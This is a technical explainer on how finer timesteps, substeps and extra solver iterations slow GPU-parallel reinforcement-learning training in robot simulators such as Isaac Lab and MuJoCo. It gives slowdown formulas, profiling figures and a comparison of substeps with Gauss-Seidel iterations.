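# The Compute Cost of Finer Timesteps and Extra Solver Iterations in GPU-Parallel Robot Simulation

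## How GPU simulators advance thousands of robots, and what the settings control

A robot simulator computes how a robot and the objects around it would move under the laws of mechanics. Researchers use simulators to train robots by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy through trial and error to favor actions that earn more numerical reward. The policy is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Training takes many trials, during which a real robot could damage itself and its surroundings. A simulated robot uses only computing time, and one graphics processor (GPU) can run thousands of copies in parallel.

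The computing time a simulation takes depends partly on a few numerical settings. The simulator advances motion in small timesteps, and within each one a solver iteratively refines an approximation of the contact forces. Shorter timesteps and more solver iterations bring the simulated motion closer to the exact solution of the equations, but they also slow training.

Until about 2021, most researchers ran the physics on CPUs and the neural network on a GPU, and constantly copied data between the two. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) put the whole training loop on the GPU. Training a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded human movements took about 39 million samples. With 4,096 copies of the humanoid running on one GPU, this took roughly six minutes, compared with about 30 hours for an earlier implementation on 16 CPU cores. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper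 on NVIDIA's later framework, Isaac Gym was the first demonstration that a single GPU could handle complex robot training from end to end.

### One control step

A GPU simulator might run 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot whose policy acts 50 times a second. Each time, the policy receives a table of observations with one row per robot and returns a table of actions in a single pass of the network. For the quadruped ANYmal, one of the Isaac Gym robots, an action is a list of twelve target angles, one per joint.

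The physics engine then advances all the copies together by several physics steps. Each physics step has three main parts:

1. Collision detection finds which bodies touch or are about to touch, and where.
2. The constraint solver looks for the forces or impulses that keep bodies apart, joints together and friction within its limits. These have to be found jointly, because a push on the foot changes the load on the knee and the hip.
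3. Integration uses the resulting accelerations or velocities to move every body to its position at the end of the step.

Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env* implements this as a short loop. The program processes the action once. For each physics step, it then writes the action to the simulator, advances the physics, and updates its record of where everything is. After the last physics step, it computes the observations. The code of Orbit, Isaac Lab's predecessor, computes the reward and checks for ended episodes at the same point. A foot that sinks into the floor and pops out again between two actions may therefore affect the observations and reward only through its after-effects, such as a torso that now moves faster.

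The layout of the loop also determines how much compute finer physics adds. Extra physics steps repeat the work inside the loop, while the policy, observation and reward code still runs once per action. The loop's share of the total time varies by task.

### How the settings nest

The physics timestep, written dt, is the simulated time the engine advances in one step. The control step, also called an environment step, is the interval between two policy actions. A 50 Hz policy acts every 0.02 s, so with a timestep of 0.005 s it needs four physics steps per action. Makoviychuk and colleagues used these values for ANYmal. In Isaac Lab, the number of physics steps per action is called "decimation". An example in the documentation of mjlab, a robot-learning framework that runs on the MuJoCo physics engine, has a timestep of 0.002 s and a decimation of 10. The policy still acts at 50 Hz, but the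 engine takes 2.5 times as many steps per action.

Some simulators also divide each requested timestep into equal substeps. Isaac Gym's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a 1/60 s timestep with two substeps. The engine takes two steps of 1/120 s each, and the user can read the state only after the second. The equivalent in Isaac Lab is a timestep of 1/120 s with a decimation of 2, in the notation of *From IsaacGymEnvs*, its guide to migrating old tasks. Both settings use the same physics step size, but decimation lets the program read the state and rewrite the commands between the two steps.

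The same FAQ uses a toy calculation to show why smaller timesteps help. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size. After one unit of time its true value is e, about 2.718. Euler's method, the simplest way to integrate, assumes that the rate stays constant during each step. One step gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is 26% too low. Two half-steps give 1.5 and then 2.25, which is 17% too low. Extending the calculation to four steps gives 2.44, which is 10% too low. Each doubling of the number of steps, and so of the work, removes somewhat less than half of the remaining error. Isaac Gym does not use this plain form of Euler's method, but every integrator has some error that depends on the step size.

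Within each substep, the constraint solver runs one or more iterations, each a pass towards a solution. The solver has converged when further iterations no longer change the answer appreciably. PhysX, the NVIDIA physics engine inside Isaac Gym, has separate counts for position and velocity iterations. Position iterations correct velocity errors and position errors, such as overlap between two bodies, while velocity iterations correct only velocity errors. MuJoCo has one count for solver iterations and another for line-search iterations, which test how far to move along the solver's search direction. Iteration counts are not directly comparable across engines because a PhysX iteration is a different and simpler operation than an iteration of MuJoCo's Newton solver, which often needs only one.

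Suppose the quadruped's engine runs four physics steps per action and four solver iterations per step, for a total of 16 iterations per action. Doubling the iterations per step or halving the timestep raises the total to 32, but halving the timestep also doubles how often the engine runs collision detection and integration.

Throughput is the number of samples produced per second of wall-clock time across all parallel environments, and interpreting it requires knowing whether it counts control steps or physics steps. If 4,096 quadrupeds each complete one control step made up of four physics steps, the simulator has run 4,096 control steps and 16,384 physics steps. Makoviychuk and colleagues reported up to 700,000 environment steps per second for Ant, a simple four-legged test robot. Ant's policy acts every 1/60 s and its physics advances by 1/120 s, so each environment step contains two physics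 steps, and the peak rate was about 1.4 million physics steps per second.

A fair comparison of physics settings keeps the policy's action rate fixed. If a user halves the timestep from 0.005 s to 0.0025 s without raising the decimation from 4 to 8, the policy acts at 100 Hz instead of 50 Hz, which changes the task. The policy can react sooner, needs twice as many samples to cover a second of experience, and has a shorter planning horizon. Makoviychuk and colleagues discounted future reward by a factor of 0.99 per control step for their simpler networks, which gives weight to roughly the next 100 control steps, or two seconds at 50 Hz and one second at 100 Hz. Any of these differences, rather than better physics, could explain a change in the trained behaviour. From here on, "finer physics" means more physics steps or more solver work per action, at the same number of actions per second.

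Isaac Lab measures the interval between rendered images in physics steps. When training with cameras, raising the decimation from 4 to 8 while keeping a render interval of 4 makes the simulator render twice per action, and the extra rendering slows training even if the physics computation takes no longer.

### The simulators, and which are current

Isaac Gym was NVIDIA's first simulator of this kind, and much of the published work on robot learning still relies on it. NVIDIA's *Isaac Gym* page now describes it as unsupported legacy software and points users to Isaac Lab. It cannot run on some newer hardware, such as the RTX 5080. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Isaac Gym Preview 4 incompatible with RTX 5080 (Blackwell SM_120)* confirms that the program contains no code for that card and will not be updated.

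Isaac Lab, the successor, is a framework for building training tasks on top of a physics engine. It uses PhysX by default but can also run the same task code on a second engine, Newton. In November 2026, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) described Isaac Lab 3.0 as the latest release. ManiSkill, a suite of manipulation tasks from a group at the University of California, San Diego, also uses PhysX.

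MuJoCo, a physics engine that DeepMind acquired in 2021, has two GPU implementations. MJX-JAX is a rewrite in the numerical library JAX, and runs on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Apple chips and Google's TPUs. MuJoCo Warp, which NVIDIA and Google DeepMind maintain together, is designed for NVIDIA GPUs and handles scenes with many contacts better. MuJoCo's developers now recommend MJX-JAX mainly for small scenes and for users who need gradients through the physics. They recommend MuJoCo Warp for everyone else, and it is also available through the same interface as MJX-JAX, under the name MJX-Warp.

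Both implementations are designed for throughput rather than latency, the time for a single simulation step. MuJoCo's developers recommend the original CPU engine where latency matters. For a single scene, MJX-JAX can be ten times slower than that engine, and it has an advantage only when simulating thousands of copies.

Newton is an open-source engine that Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA developed and handed to the Linux Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2025). It is separate from MuJoCo's Newton solver, though the two are related in practice because the engine uses MuJoCo Warp as its primary backend. Version 1.0 came out at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026. By the time of Isaac Sim 6.2, a recent version of NVIDIA's general-purpose robot simulator, Newton had reached version 1.6.1 and MuJoCo Warp 3.12.0 (NVIDIA, *Release notes*).

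A group of university and industry researchers released Genesis in December 2024. It combines a rigid-body engine with solvers for liquids, cloth and other soft matter. Both Genesis and ManiSkill were still getting new releases in 2025.

### Why coarse settings give a policy something to exploit

The engine computes positions only once per timestep, and between updates a body travels its speed multiplied by the timestep. A foot that comes down at 3 m/s travels 2.5 cm in 1/120 s, 1.5 cm in 0.005 s and 6 mm in 0.002 s. With the 1/120 s timestep, a foot 1 mm above the floor at one update can be 2.4 cm inside it at the next, before the engine detects any contact. To prevent this, engines create contacts slightly early, once two surfaces come within a set margin. This fails when a body crosses the whole margin in one step, which is more likely with a long timestep.

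Once the foot is inside the floor, the engine has to push it out. Removing 2.5 cm of overlap in one step of 1/120 s takes an upward speed of 3 m/s, the same speed at which the foot entered. PhysX users can cap the correction speed, and velocity iterations help remove the speed left over after the correction. Any excess speed that remains gives the robot energy that its motors didn't supply, which it can use to jump.

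Too few solver iterations cause a different kind of error. A solver that handles constraints one at a time disturbs some while correcting others. For example, lifting the foot out of the floor may bend the knee past its limit, and correcting the knee may push the foot back down. More passes reduce these errors. If the solver stops early, bodies still overlap, feet slip where friction should hold them, and joints stretch if the engine holds them together with solver constraints. Isaac Gym and MuJoCo both represent an ordinary robot arm or leg by its joint angles, so its links cannot separate, and the remaining error appears in contacts, joint limits and any closed loops in the mechanism. MuJoCo's developers warn that cutting the iteration limits too far can make a simulation inaccurate or unstable.

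Errors like these can be acceptable in animation if the result looks right, but a learning algorithm reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that depends on the errors. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) noted in *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* that simulators from games and film often trade accuracy for stability, for instance by ignoring gyroscopic forces or altering velocities directly, and that an optimising agent can quickly discover and use such deviations. They credited the observation to the artist and researcher Karl Sims. Simulator exploitation occurs when a policy earns reward through behaviour that works only because the simulated physics is wrong. Coarse settings are not the only cause, because a gyroscopic force that the engine leaves out is missing at any timestep.

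Running thousands of copies makes a policy more likely to encounter simulator glitches. Makoviychuk and colleagues simulated a humanoid at about 200,000 environment steps per second. At that rate, a glitch that occurs once in a million control steps turns up about every five seconds of training, and nothing in the reward marks it as a glitch. If the policy can learn to trigger it, it will probably do so more and more often.

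For MJX-JAX, MuJoCo's developers advise cutting solver iterations until the simulation is only just stable. They argue that accurate solver forces matter less in reinforcement learning because researchers often add noise to the physics anyway through domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and mass between simulated copies so that the policy will cope with a real robot. This argument is reasonable for errors that behave like noise, but less convincing for an error that has the same direction in every copy, because a policy can learn to depend on it even when friction varies.

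## Estimating the slowdown before a run

Finer timesteps and extra solver iterations add work only inside the physics loop, so the slowdown depends on how much of the training time that loop already takes. A user can estimate the slowdown from a few timings at the current settings.

### One control step, term by term

Consider one control step, during which the simulator advances all its robots together. Let n be the number of physics steps per action and k the number of solver iterations per physics step. Then:

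control step time = n × (c + d + k × s) + p

Here c is the time for collision detection, s is the time for one solver iteration, and d is the time for dynamics work, such as integration, that each physics step needs regardless of the iteration count. The last term, p, is the time spent once per action on observations, rewards and policy inference, which means running the network to get the next actions.

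The term d can also include code from outside the physics engine. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained an ANYmal quadruped in Isaac Gym, using a small neural network to imitate the robot's motors. The network ran several times per action along with the physics, so halving the timestep in such a setup also doubles the number of motor calculations.

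Training adds the time for learning. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm in this field, each robot takes H control steps with the current policy. This stretch of experience is a rollout. The learner then updates the network on the samples from all the robots, which takes a time U:

training iteration time = H × control step time + U

*FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on a different learning algorithm, estimates training time with a similar sum. It times environment interaction separately for each task, but times the learning updates on only two representative tasks and reuses those figures for the rest. This works because the update time depends mainly on the network and the optimizer. For the same reason, a user who changes only the physics settings needs to re-estimate only the time for the physics loop.

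### The slowdown rule

Let f be the fraction of total training time that the physics loop takes at the current settings, and suppose that new settings multiply the physics work by r. The physics used to take f of the old total and now takes r × f, while everything else still takes 1 − f. So:

slowdown = (1 − f) + r × f = 1 + f(r − 1)

The quadruped from the previous section uses four physics steps per action and four solver iterations per step. The timings here are illustrative. Each physics step takes 0.5 ms for collision detection, 0.25 ms for fixed dynamics work and 0.25 ms for each solver iteration, for a total of 1.75 ms. The four physics steps therefore take 7 ms per action. Observations, rewards and inference add 1 ms, and the learning update adds an average of 2 ms. Physics takes 7 ms of the 10 ms total, so f is 0.7.

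| Illustrative setting | Physics steps per action | Iterations per step | Physics time | Total time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 7 ms | 10 ms | 1.0 |
| Half the timestep | 8 | 4 | 14 ms | 17 ms | 1.7 |
| A quarter of the timestep | 16 | 4 | 28 ms | 31 ms | 3.1 |
| Twice the iterations | 4 | 8 | 11 ms | 14 ms | 1.4 |
| Four times the iterations | 4 | 16 | 19 ms | 22 ms | 2.2 |

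Halving the timestep slows training by a factor of 1.7, while doubling the solver iterations slows it by a factor of only 1.4, because extra iterations don't repeat collision detection or the fixed work. The same rule gives the slowdown from extra iterations if f is replaced with the share of time spent on solver iterations alone. Here that share is 4 ms out of 10 ms, so the slowdown is 1 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 1.4. The gap between the two options is largest in scenes where collision detection takes a long time, for example because the objects have detailed meshes.

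The fraction f rises as the physics gets finer. After the first halving of the timestep, physics takes 14 ms out of 17 ms, or 82%, so a second halving slows training by a further factor of 1.82. Each later halving comes closer to doubling the training time. By the same rule, doubling the timestep when f = 0.7 would cut training time by 35%, and eliminating the physics time entirely could cut it by only 70%.

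In the rule, c, d and s are constants and k is the number of iterations that actually run. If the solver can stop once it has converged, a shorter timestep may need fewer iterations per step, and a higher iteration limit may slow the simulation less than the rule predicts. The rule gives the slowdown per sample. Rudin and colleagues trained their policy with 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes. A slowdown of 1.7 would stretch that to at most 34 minutes if the policy still needed 1,500 updates.

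### How much of the time physics takes

Rudin and colleagues profiled their training at different numbers of robots. Simulation took the most time in a control step, followed by computing observations and rewards. Both times grew slowly with the number of robots, while inference for the policy and the motor network took nearly constant time. They also timed a whole training iteration with a fixed batch of 98,304 samples. More robots shortened every part of it except the learning update, which always processed the same number of samples. The fraction f therefore depends on the number of robots, because the update takes up a larger share of the total as parallelism reduces the simulation time per sample. A value measured with 512 robots will probably be too high for a run with 4,096.

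The profile dates from 2021 and covers one robot on one older GPU. More recent measurements show that f can be close to 1 or below 0.1, depending on the task.

The slowdown is largest in scenes where physics takes up most of the run time. In *CRESSim-Neo*, Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026) measured the throughput of their surgical robot simulator when stepping the environments without learning and during full PPO training. For most of the heavier tasks, which involve soft tissue or fluids, the two figures were close. Learning added little time, so doubling the physics work in such a scene would nearly halve training throughput. Their engine uses a different method from PhysX and MuJoCo, but the arithmetic applies to any engine.

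This kind of comparison gives a quick estimate of f for any task with both figures. If a simulator runs 500,000 control steps per second alone and 350,000 during training, stepping takes 350,000 / 500,000 = 0.7 of the training time. The true physics fraction is somewhat lower, because stepping an environment usually includes computing observations and rewards. The estimate can also be off if the robots behave differently in the two tests. Ou and colleagues sent zero actions in their pure stepping test, and a robot given zero actions may touch fewer things than one that is learning.

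Physics often takes a much smaller fraction of training time when the robot learns from camera images. In two such tasks in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a robot-learning framework built on MuJoCo's GPU implementation, physics, rendering and inference together took only 9% of PPO training time for a cart balancing a pole and 43% for a Franka robot arm. Most of the rest went to updating the image-processing network. Because those figures include rendering and inference, doubling the physics work would add at most 9% to the cart's training time and 43% to the arm's. Quadrupling it would add at most 27% to the cart's.

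Algorithms that learn more from each simulated sample also lower f. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, trained a humanoid to imitate recorded human movements, with 4,096 copies running in MuJoCo Warp. The policy learns mostly from a neural network that predicts how the robot will move, so it needs little simulation per update. One training iteration took 122 ms on an RTX 4090:

- 70 ms for updates to the policy and to the critic, a network that estimates future reward
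- 21 ms for updates to the predictive model
- 31 ms for collecting data in the simulator, of which the physics computation itself took only about 11 ms

Most of the remaining 20 ms of data collection was time lost between GPU operations. The physics fraction is therefore between 11/122 (9%) and 31/122 (25%), depending on how much of the lost time belongs to the physics steps. Doubling the number of physics steps would slow this training by 9% to 25%, far less than it would slow training for a typical PPO user with the same robot and engine as Chen.

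### The fraction changes as contacts change

Collision detection and the solver both take longer when more bodies touch, and the number of contacts changes as a policy learns. Rudin and colleagues found that simulation took about twice as long in the first minutes of training as at the end. They placed many robots close together at the start, and PhysX detects contacts between neighbouring robots even when it then ignores them. The robots later spread out over the terrain. As they learned not to fall, they also made fewer contacts with their knees and bodies and needed fewer time-consuming resets.

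Suppose physics takes 14 ms per control step in the first minutes of training and the illustrative 7 ms by the end. Then f falls from 0.82 to 0.7, and halving the timestep slows training by a factor of 1.82 at the start and 1.7 at the end. The slowdown factor changes little, but the extra time per control step falls from 14 ms to 7 ms. A forecast of hours rather than a slowdown factor should therefore use timings from more than one stage of training.

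In manipulation, contacts may increase during training, as a hand that at first misses the object learns to hold it. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) tests MuJoCo Warp on 512 copies of a scene with stacked cubes, capsules and spheres. The time per step often grew faster than the number of contacts, and it varied more than in the paper's own engine. The test was run by developers of a competing engine on only one kind of scene, but it suggests that timings from the first minute of a grasping task could badly underestimate how long each physics step takes later in training.

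### When simulation and learning overlap

The formula adds simulation time to learning time, which is right for standard PPO because the learner needs samples from the current policy, and the simulator then needs the updated policy before it can continue. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *UniLab* that this leaves little opportunity to overlap simulation with learning.

Algorithms that can learn from older data can collect data and learn at the same time. He, Bakowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model*, trained a simulated human body with about 700 muscles and collected new data on the GPU while the learner worked on data from earlier iterations. They describe the time per iteration as the larger of the collection and learning times, instead of their sum. For example, if collection took 60 ms and learning took 90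 ms, finer physics could lengthen collection by up to 50% without slowing training.

That is a best case, because simulation and learning share one GPU. When Jia and colleagues overlapped MuJoCo Warp with learning, the training cycle became longer because the two competed for the same processor. When they moved the physics to the CPU, data collection finished before the learning update did. Chen expected little benefit from overlap on a single GPU, since the GPU was completely idle for only 8–11% of each iteration. He and colleagues did cut their iteration time from 1.89 s to 0.22 s, but they also made several other changes, so it is unclear how much overlap contributed. On a single GPU, a cautious user should assume that the simulation and learning times add together.

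### Why idle GPU capacity cannot absorb extra physics steps

A GPU can advance thousands of robots in parallel because they are independent of one another, but it must compute each robot's physics steps in order. Each step starts from the positions and velocities that the previous step produced, and the engine cannot compute the force on a foot until it has determined whether the foot has landed. Solver iterations must also run in order, since each one improves on the result of the last.

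If 4,096 robots occupy only half of a GPU, adding another 4,096 may barely increase the time per step. Halving the timestep for the original 4,096 doubles the number of steps, which the GPU has to run one after the other, and each step still leaves half of the hardware idle.

Each round also has a fixed overhead. A physics step consists of many small GPU programs, called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. The simulator in *FabricBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle cloth, launches 519 kernels per substep, which takes 19.8 ms with ordinary launches. Recording the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with a single command, cut the time to about 6.8 ms. Almost two thirds of the original time was therefore launch overhead, which doesn't depend on the amount of physics and would have added about 13 ms to every additional substep.

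Some of the time lost in Chen's profile had the same cause. Recording the whole data collection step as a graph shortened a training iteration from 127.5 ms to 118.5 ms. It helps to check for this kind of overhead before switching to finer timesteps, since removing it makes every physics step faster.

### What more environments can recover

Adding robots can use GPU capacity that extra physics steps leave idle. As an illustration, suppose 4,096 robots each run for 24 control steps per rollout. Each control step takes 8 ms, excluding learning, and the learning update takes 48 ms. One training iteration then takes 24 × 8 + 48 = 240 ms and produces 98,304 samples. Halving the timestep raises the time per control step to 15 ms and the time per iteration to 408 ms.

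Suppose the GPU can simulate 8,192 robots without taking longer per step. They need 12 control steps to produce the same 98,304 samples, so an iteration takes 12 × 15 + 48 = 228 ms. Throughput is slightly higher than before the timestep was halved.

Coarse physics could also have used the spare capacity. With 8,192 robots and the original timestep, an iteration would take 12 × 8 + 48 = 144 ms, so finer physics still slows training by a factor of 1.58 at that number of robots. Adding environments can recover lost throughput only if the run was not already using as many as the GPU and the algorithm could use.

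Once the GPU is saturated, doubling the number of robots doubles the time per step, so throughput stops rising. In experiments by Rudin and colleagues, training time improved almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, after which the gains slowed. The saturation point depends on the scene. On an RTX 4090, Ou and colleagues reached 2.03 million control steps per second with 8,192 copies of a cart balancing a pole. In the same tests, a soft-object pushing task saturated at around 512 copies and peaked at 8,860 control steps per second.

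The numerical method also affects how throughput scales with the number of environments. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) compares two ways of integrating the motion of the same muscle-driven human model on the same GPU. Throughput peaked at about 8,000 environments with a fixed timestep, but was still rising at about 32,000 with a timestep that adapts to the motion.

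When gaps between kernel launches dominate, adding environments won't shorten a step, but it can still raise the number of samples per second, because a launch takes about as long for 8,192 robots as for 4,096. Genesis World's *Profiling simulation performance*, part of the Genesis documentation, therefore seems too strong in warning that extra environments won't help until the user removes the gaps. The warning holds if the program also runs CPU code for each robot separately.

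**Memory.** Each added robot needs memory for its state and contacts, and Ou and colleagues report that memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of environments. Rudin and colleagues needed about 6 GB to train 4,096 robots on rough terrain without graphics, and 9 GB with graphics. They could simulate little more than 16,384 robots on that terrain with one workstation GPU. Extra physics steps can reuse the same memory, so a user may have enough memory for finer physics but not for the extra robots that would offset the slowdown.

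Doubling the number of robots at a fixed batch size halves the rollout length, which is the number of consecutive control steps each robot contributes. PPO estimates how good an action was partly from the rewards that follow it, and a short rollout contains few of them. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered below about 25 consecutive steps, or half a second of simulated time. The 12-step rollouts in the example above would be far too short for their task.

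A user could instead keep 24 steps and let the batch grow to 196,608 samples. In the example, this produces the same number of samples per second but half as many policy updates. Rudin and colleagues found that larger batches led to higher rewards but longer training. For their task, the best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with a batch of roughly 100,000 or 200,000 samples.

Makoviychuk and colleagues saw similar limits in other Isaac Gym tasks when they added environments and shortened the rollouts in proportion. Training on Ant did not benefit from going beyond 8,192 environments with 16-step rollouts. The humanoid trained best with 4,096 environments and 32 steps, and with more environments it took longer to train and walked less well. When they doubled all the rollout lengths, the humanoid learned to walk even with 16,384 environments and 16 steps. Since 16-step rollouts had worked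 poorly with half as many environments, batch size seems to matter as well as rollout length.

A robot hand that turns a cube still learned with 16,384 environments and rollouts of only eight steps. In *GGraph* (2026), however, where simulated robots learn to explore unknown areas, early learning slowed at 2,048 robots, also with eight steps per rollout. The shortest workable rollout depends on the task, so a user who plans to offset the slowdown from finer physics by adding environments should first test the shorter rollouts at the old physics settings.

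## Smaller steps or more iterations: what the same compute buys in PhysX and similar solvers

In the quadruped example, doubling the solver iterations slowed training by a factor of 1.4, and halving the timestep slowed it by a factor of 1.7. Choosing between them also requires knowing how much error each removes, which can differ greatly. Smaller steps can remove far more error per solver pass than extra iterations in solvers that handle constraints one at a time, as PhysX does. Repeating collision detection at every step reduces this advantage, but the solver that NVIDIA recommends for PhysX avoids most of the repetition.

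### One pass of a Gauss-Seidel solver

The Gauss-Seidel method solves a set of coupled equations one at a time and uses each new result immediately in the next equation. In a physics engine, each equation belongs to a constraint, such as a contact or a joint limit. The older PhysX solver is Projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS). "Projected" means the solver clamps each impulse to its allowed range, so a contact can push but never pull.

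Two boxes of equal mass are stacked on a floor. Gravity has just given both a downward speed of 1 unit, and the solver has to compute the impulses that stop them.

1. At the floor contact, the lower box is moving into the floor at speed 1. The solver applies an upward impulse that stops it.
2. At the contact between the boxes, the upper box is now moving into the lower one at speed 1. The solver pushes them apart with equal and opposite impulses, which leaves both moving down at 0.5.
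3. The lower box is moving into the floor again, so the solver makes a second pass. Both boxes end that pass moving down at 0.25.

Each pass halves the remaining speed. Four passes leave 6% of it and ten leave 0.1%.

If the upper box is 100 times heavier than the lower one, the second impulse still brings the two boxes to a common speed, but the lower box is so light that the upper one loses only about 1% of its speed per pass. After 100 passes, 37% of the original speed remains. Havok (2026), a developer of game physics software, gives the same explanation for why large mass ratios limit the correction per iteration. Long chains of bodies also converge slowly, because a correction at one end may need many passes to reach the other.

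Many engines reduce the problem by warm starting, or beginning each step with the impulses from the previous one. A resting stack can then converge over several timesteps. Games typically use only four to eight iterations, according to Erin Catto's 2024 comparison of eight solvers for Box2D, a 2D game-physics engine. Warm starting should help less when a robot's foot lands, because a new contact has no earlier impulse to start from.

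### Why substeps remove more position error

*Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey et al., 2019) compared a single step of length dt with n solver iterations to n substeps of length dt/n with one iteration each. Both methods use n solver passes, but the substeps left much less error. This result goes against the usual preference in computer graphics for large steps, each solved thoroughly.

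The explanation starts with what happens before the solver acts. Suppose a weight hangs at rest from a rigid support. The engine first applies gravity as if the support weren't there, then moves the weight at its new speed:

speed gained = g × dt

distance dropped = speed gained × dt = g × dt²

In one timestep of 1/60 s, the weight gains 0.16 m/s and drops 2.7 mm, and the solver has to correct both errors. In a substep a tenth as long, it gains 0.016 m/s and drops 0.027 mm, so the speed error is 10 times smaller and the position error 100 times smaller. The same scaling holds for any external force, since a force f moves a mass m by dt² × f/m in one step.

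There are also ten times as many drops, however, and ten iterations on the large step would have removed some error too. A simplified calculation with one constraint shows which effect is larger. Suppose each pass removes a small fraction q of the position error. The weight settles where the solver removes as much error per step as gravity adds:

- One step with n iterations: error × n × q ≈ g × dt², so error ≈ g × dt² / (n × q)
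- n substeps with one iteration each: error × q ≈ g × (dt/n)², so error ≈ g × dt² / (n² × q)

For the same number of passes, substeps leave n times less error. In other words, n substeps are worth about n² iterations.

This holds only if the solver converges slowly, so that n × q is well below 1. If each pass removes half of the error, as with the two equal boxes, ten iterations leave about 0.1% of the original 2.7 mm drop and ten substeps leave about 1%. Extra iterations are more accurate in that case, although both errors are under 0.03 mm. Substeps therefore have the greatest advantage over iterations for heavy loads on light parts, tall stacks and long chains.

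### What the experiments measured

Macklin and colleagues first tested a one-dimensional chain of 20 particles, each with a mass of 1 kg, joined by links of 1 cm. A weight hung from the bottom made the mass ratio 1:100,000. With 100 iterations per frame, the position of the bottom particle was wrong by up to 322.1 m. With 100 substeps, the error was 3.2 m. This hundredfold reduction matches the calculation above for n = 100. An error of 3.2 m still makes the simulation useless for a chain about 20 cm long, so substeps don't make every mass ratio workable.

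The other tests ran on an RTX 2080 Ti GPU. A frame here is the simulated time between two displayed images, and it corresponds to one requested timestep.

| Scene | Solver work per frame | Time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging cloth | 40 iterations | 1.8 ms | More stretching |
| Hanging cloth | 40 substeps | 2.4 ms | Much less stretching |
| Cloth of 150,000 particles draped over an object | 30 iterations | 12.4 ms | Visible stretching |
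| Cloth of 150,000 particles draped over an object | 30 substeps | 13.5 ms | Much less stretching |
| Elastic beam | 100 iterations | 4 ms | Sags to the ground |
| Elastic beam | 100 substeps | 6 ms | Supports itself |
| Rigid chain, mass ratio 1:1,000 | 100 iterations | 4 ms | Joints visibly separate |
| Rigid chain, mass ratio 1:1,000 | 500 iterations | 17 ms | Still stretches |
| Rigid chain, mass ratio 1:1,000 | 100 substeps | 6 ms | Stiff and stable |

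In the rigid chain test, the most relevant one for robotics, going from 100 to 500 iterations added 13 ms, or about 0.033 ms per iteration. Replacing 100 iterations with 100 substeps of one iteration each added about 2 ms, so each substep took roughly as long as 1.6 iterations. These figures are rough because the published times are rounded to whole milliseconds.

In another test, a heavy box sat on a stack of rigid capsules. With 100 iterations the capsules sank into each other and the stack collapsed, but with 100 substeps the stack stayed up.

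Collision detection ran only once per frame in these tests. The substeps all reused the same list of contacts, which is why each one added so little time.

Two other features of the tests limit how directly the results apply to PhysX. The GPU versions used Jacobi iteration, which computes all the corrections from the same starting state instead of one after another. Macklin and colleagues state that their approach also works with Gauss-Seidel iteration, but they give no timings for it. The tests also used extended position-based dynamics (XPBD), which Macklin, Müller and Chentanez designed in *XPBD* to keep a material's stiffness independent of the timestep and iteration count. XPBD begins each step with zero impulses, so the runs with many iterations did not benefit from warm starting. A PGS engine with warm starting might have done better in the resting scenes.

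### What repeated collision detection adds

To reuse contacts safely, Macklin and colleagues predict each body's movement over the whole frame and create contacts wherever surfaces might meet. The engine still needs the distance between the surfaces at each substep. Catto stores each contact point relative to the two bodies, so the engine can recalculate that distance with a little vector arithmetic as the bodies move. He thinks this made the approach practical, more than the substeps themselves did, because finding the contact points again at every substep would take too long.

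A middle option is to repeat only part of collision detection at each substep. Collision detection usually has a broad phase, which quickly finds pairs of objects that might touch, and a narrow phase, which computes the actual contacts. The engine in *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* (2023) runs the broad phase once per step and the narrow phase at every substep.

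The main robot simulators differ in what a substep repeats:

- **PhysX, including Isaac Lab and Isaac Gym.** According to NVIDIA's *Simulation*, a chapter of the PhysX manual, the simplest way to substep is to call the engine's simulate function several times. Each call includes collision detection. Isaac Lab's decimation works the same way. NVIDIA doesn't spell out how Isaac Gym implements its substep setting, but its tuning guide, *Simulation Tuning*, describes iterations as much cheaper than a substep, which would make sense if each substep were a full physics step.
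- **Genesis.** Each substep advances the rigid-body solver by dt divided by the number of substeps, and Genesis World's *Theory and Modeling* lists collision detection as one of the three parts of a rigid-body step. Genesis therefore appears to repeat it at every substep.
- **Newton.** The user chooses. The documentation for Newton has examples that detect collisions at every substep, every few substeps or once per frame. Most basic examples use the first option, and scenes with expensive contact geometry commonly use the last. With Newton's MuJoCo solver, the default is for MuJoCo to generate its own contacts, so this choice applies only if the user turns that off.

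In the illustrative timings for the quadruped, collision detection took 0.5 ms per physics step, other fixed work took 0.25 ms, and each iteration took 0.25 ms.

| Work within one original timestep | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 step, 4 iterations | 1.75 ms |
| 4 substeps of 1 iteration, collision detection once | 2.5 ms |
| 4 substeps of 1 iteration, collision detection every time | 4.0 ms |
| 1 step, 13 iterations | 4.0 ms |

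With repeated collision detection, the four substeps take as long as 13 iterations. For a slowly converging problem, they are about as effective as 4² = 16 iterations, so their advantage nearly disappears. It returns with more substeps, since eight take 8 ms, the time of 29 iterations, but are about as effective as 64.

If a substep with one iteration takes as long as R iterations, then n substeps take about as long as n × R iterations and reduce solver error about as much as n² iterations. As a rough rule, then, substeps are the better use of compute once n exceeds R. R was about 1.6 in the rigid-chain test and is 4 in the quadruped example. It could be 20 in a scene with detailed meshes, where a user with time for only four or five substeps would do better with more iterations. The rule covers only the error left by the solver, not the benefit of finding new contacts sooner, which may be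 the main reason to shorten the timestep for a fast-moving foot.

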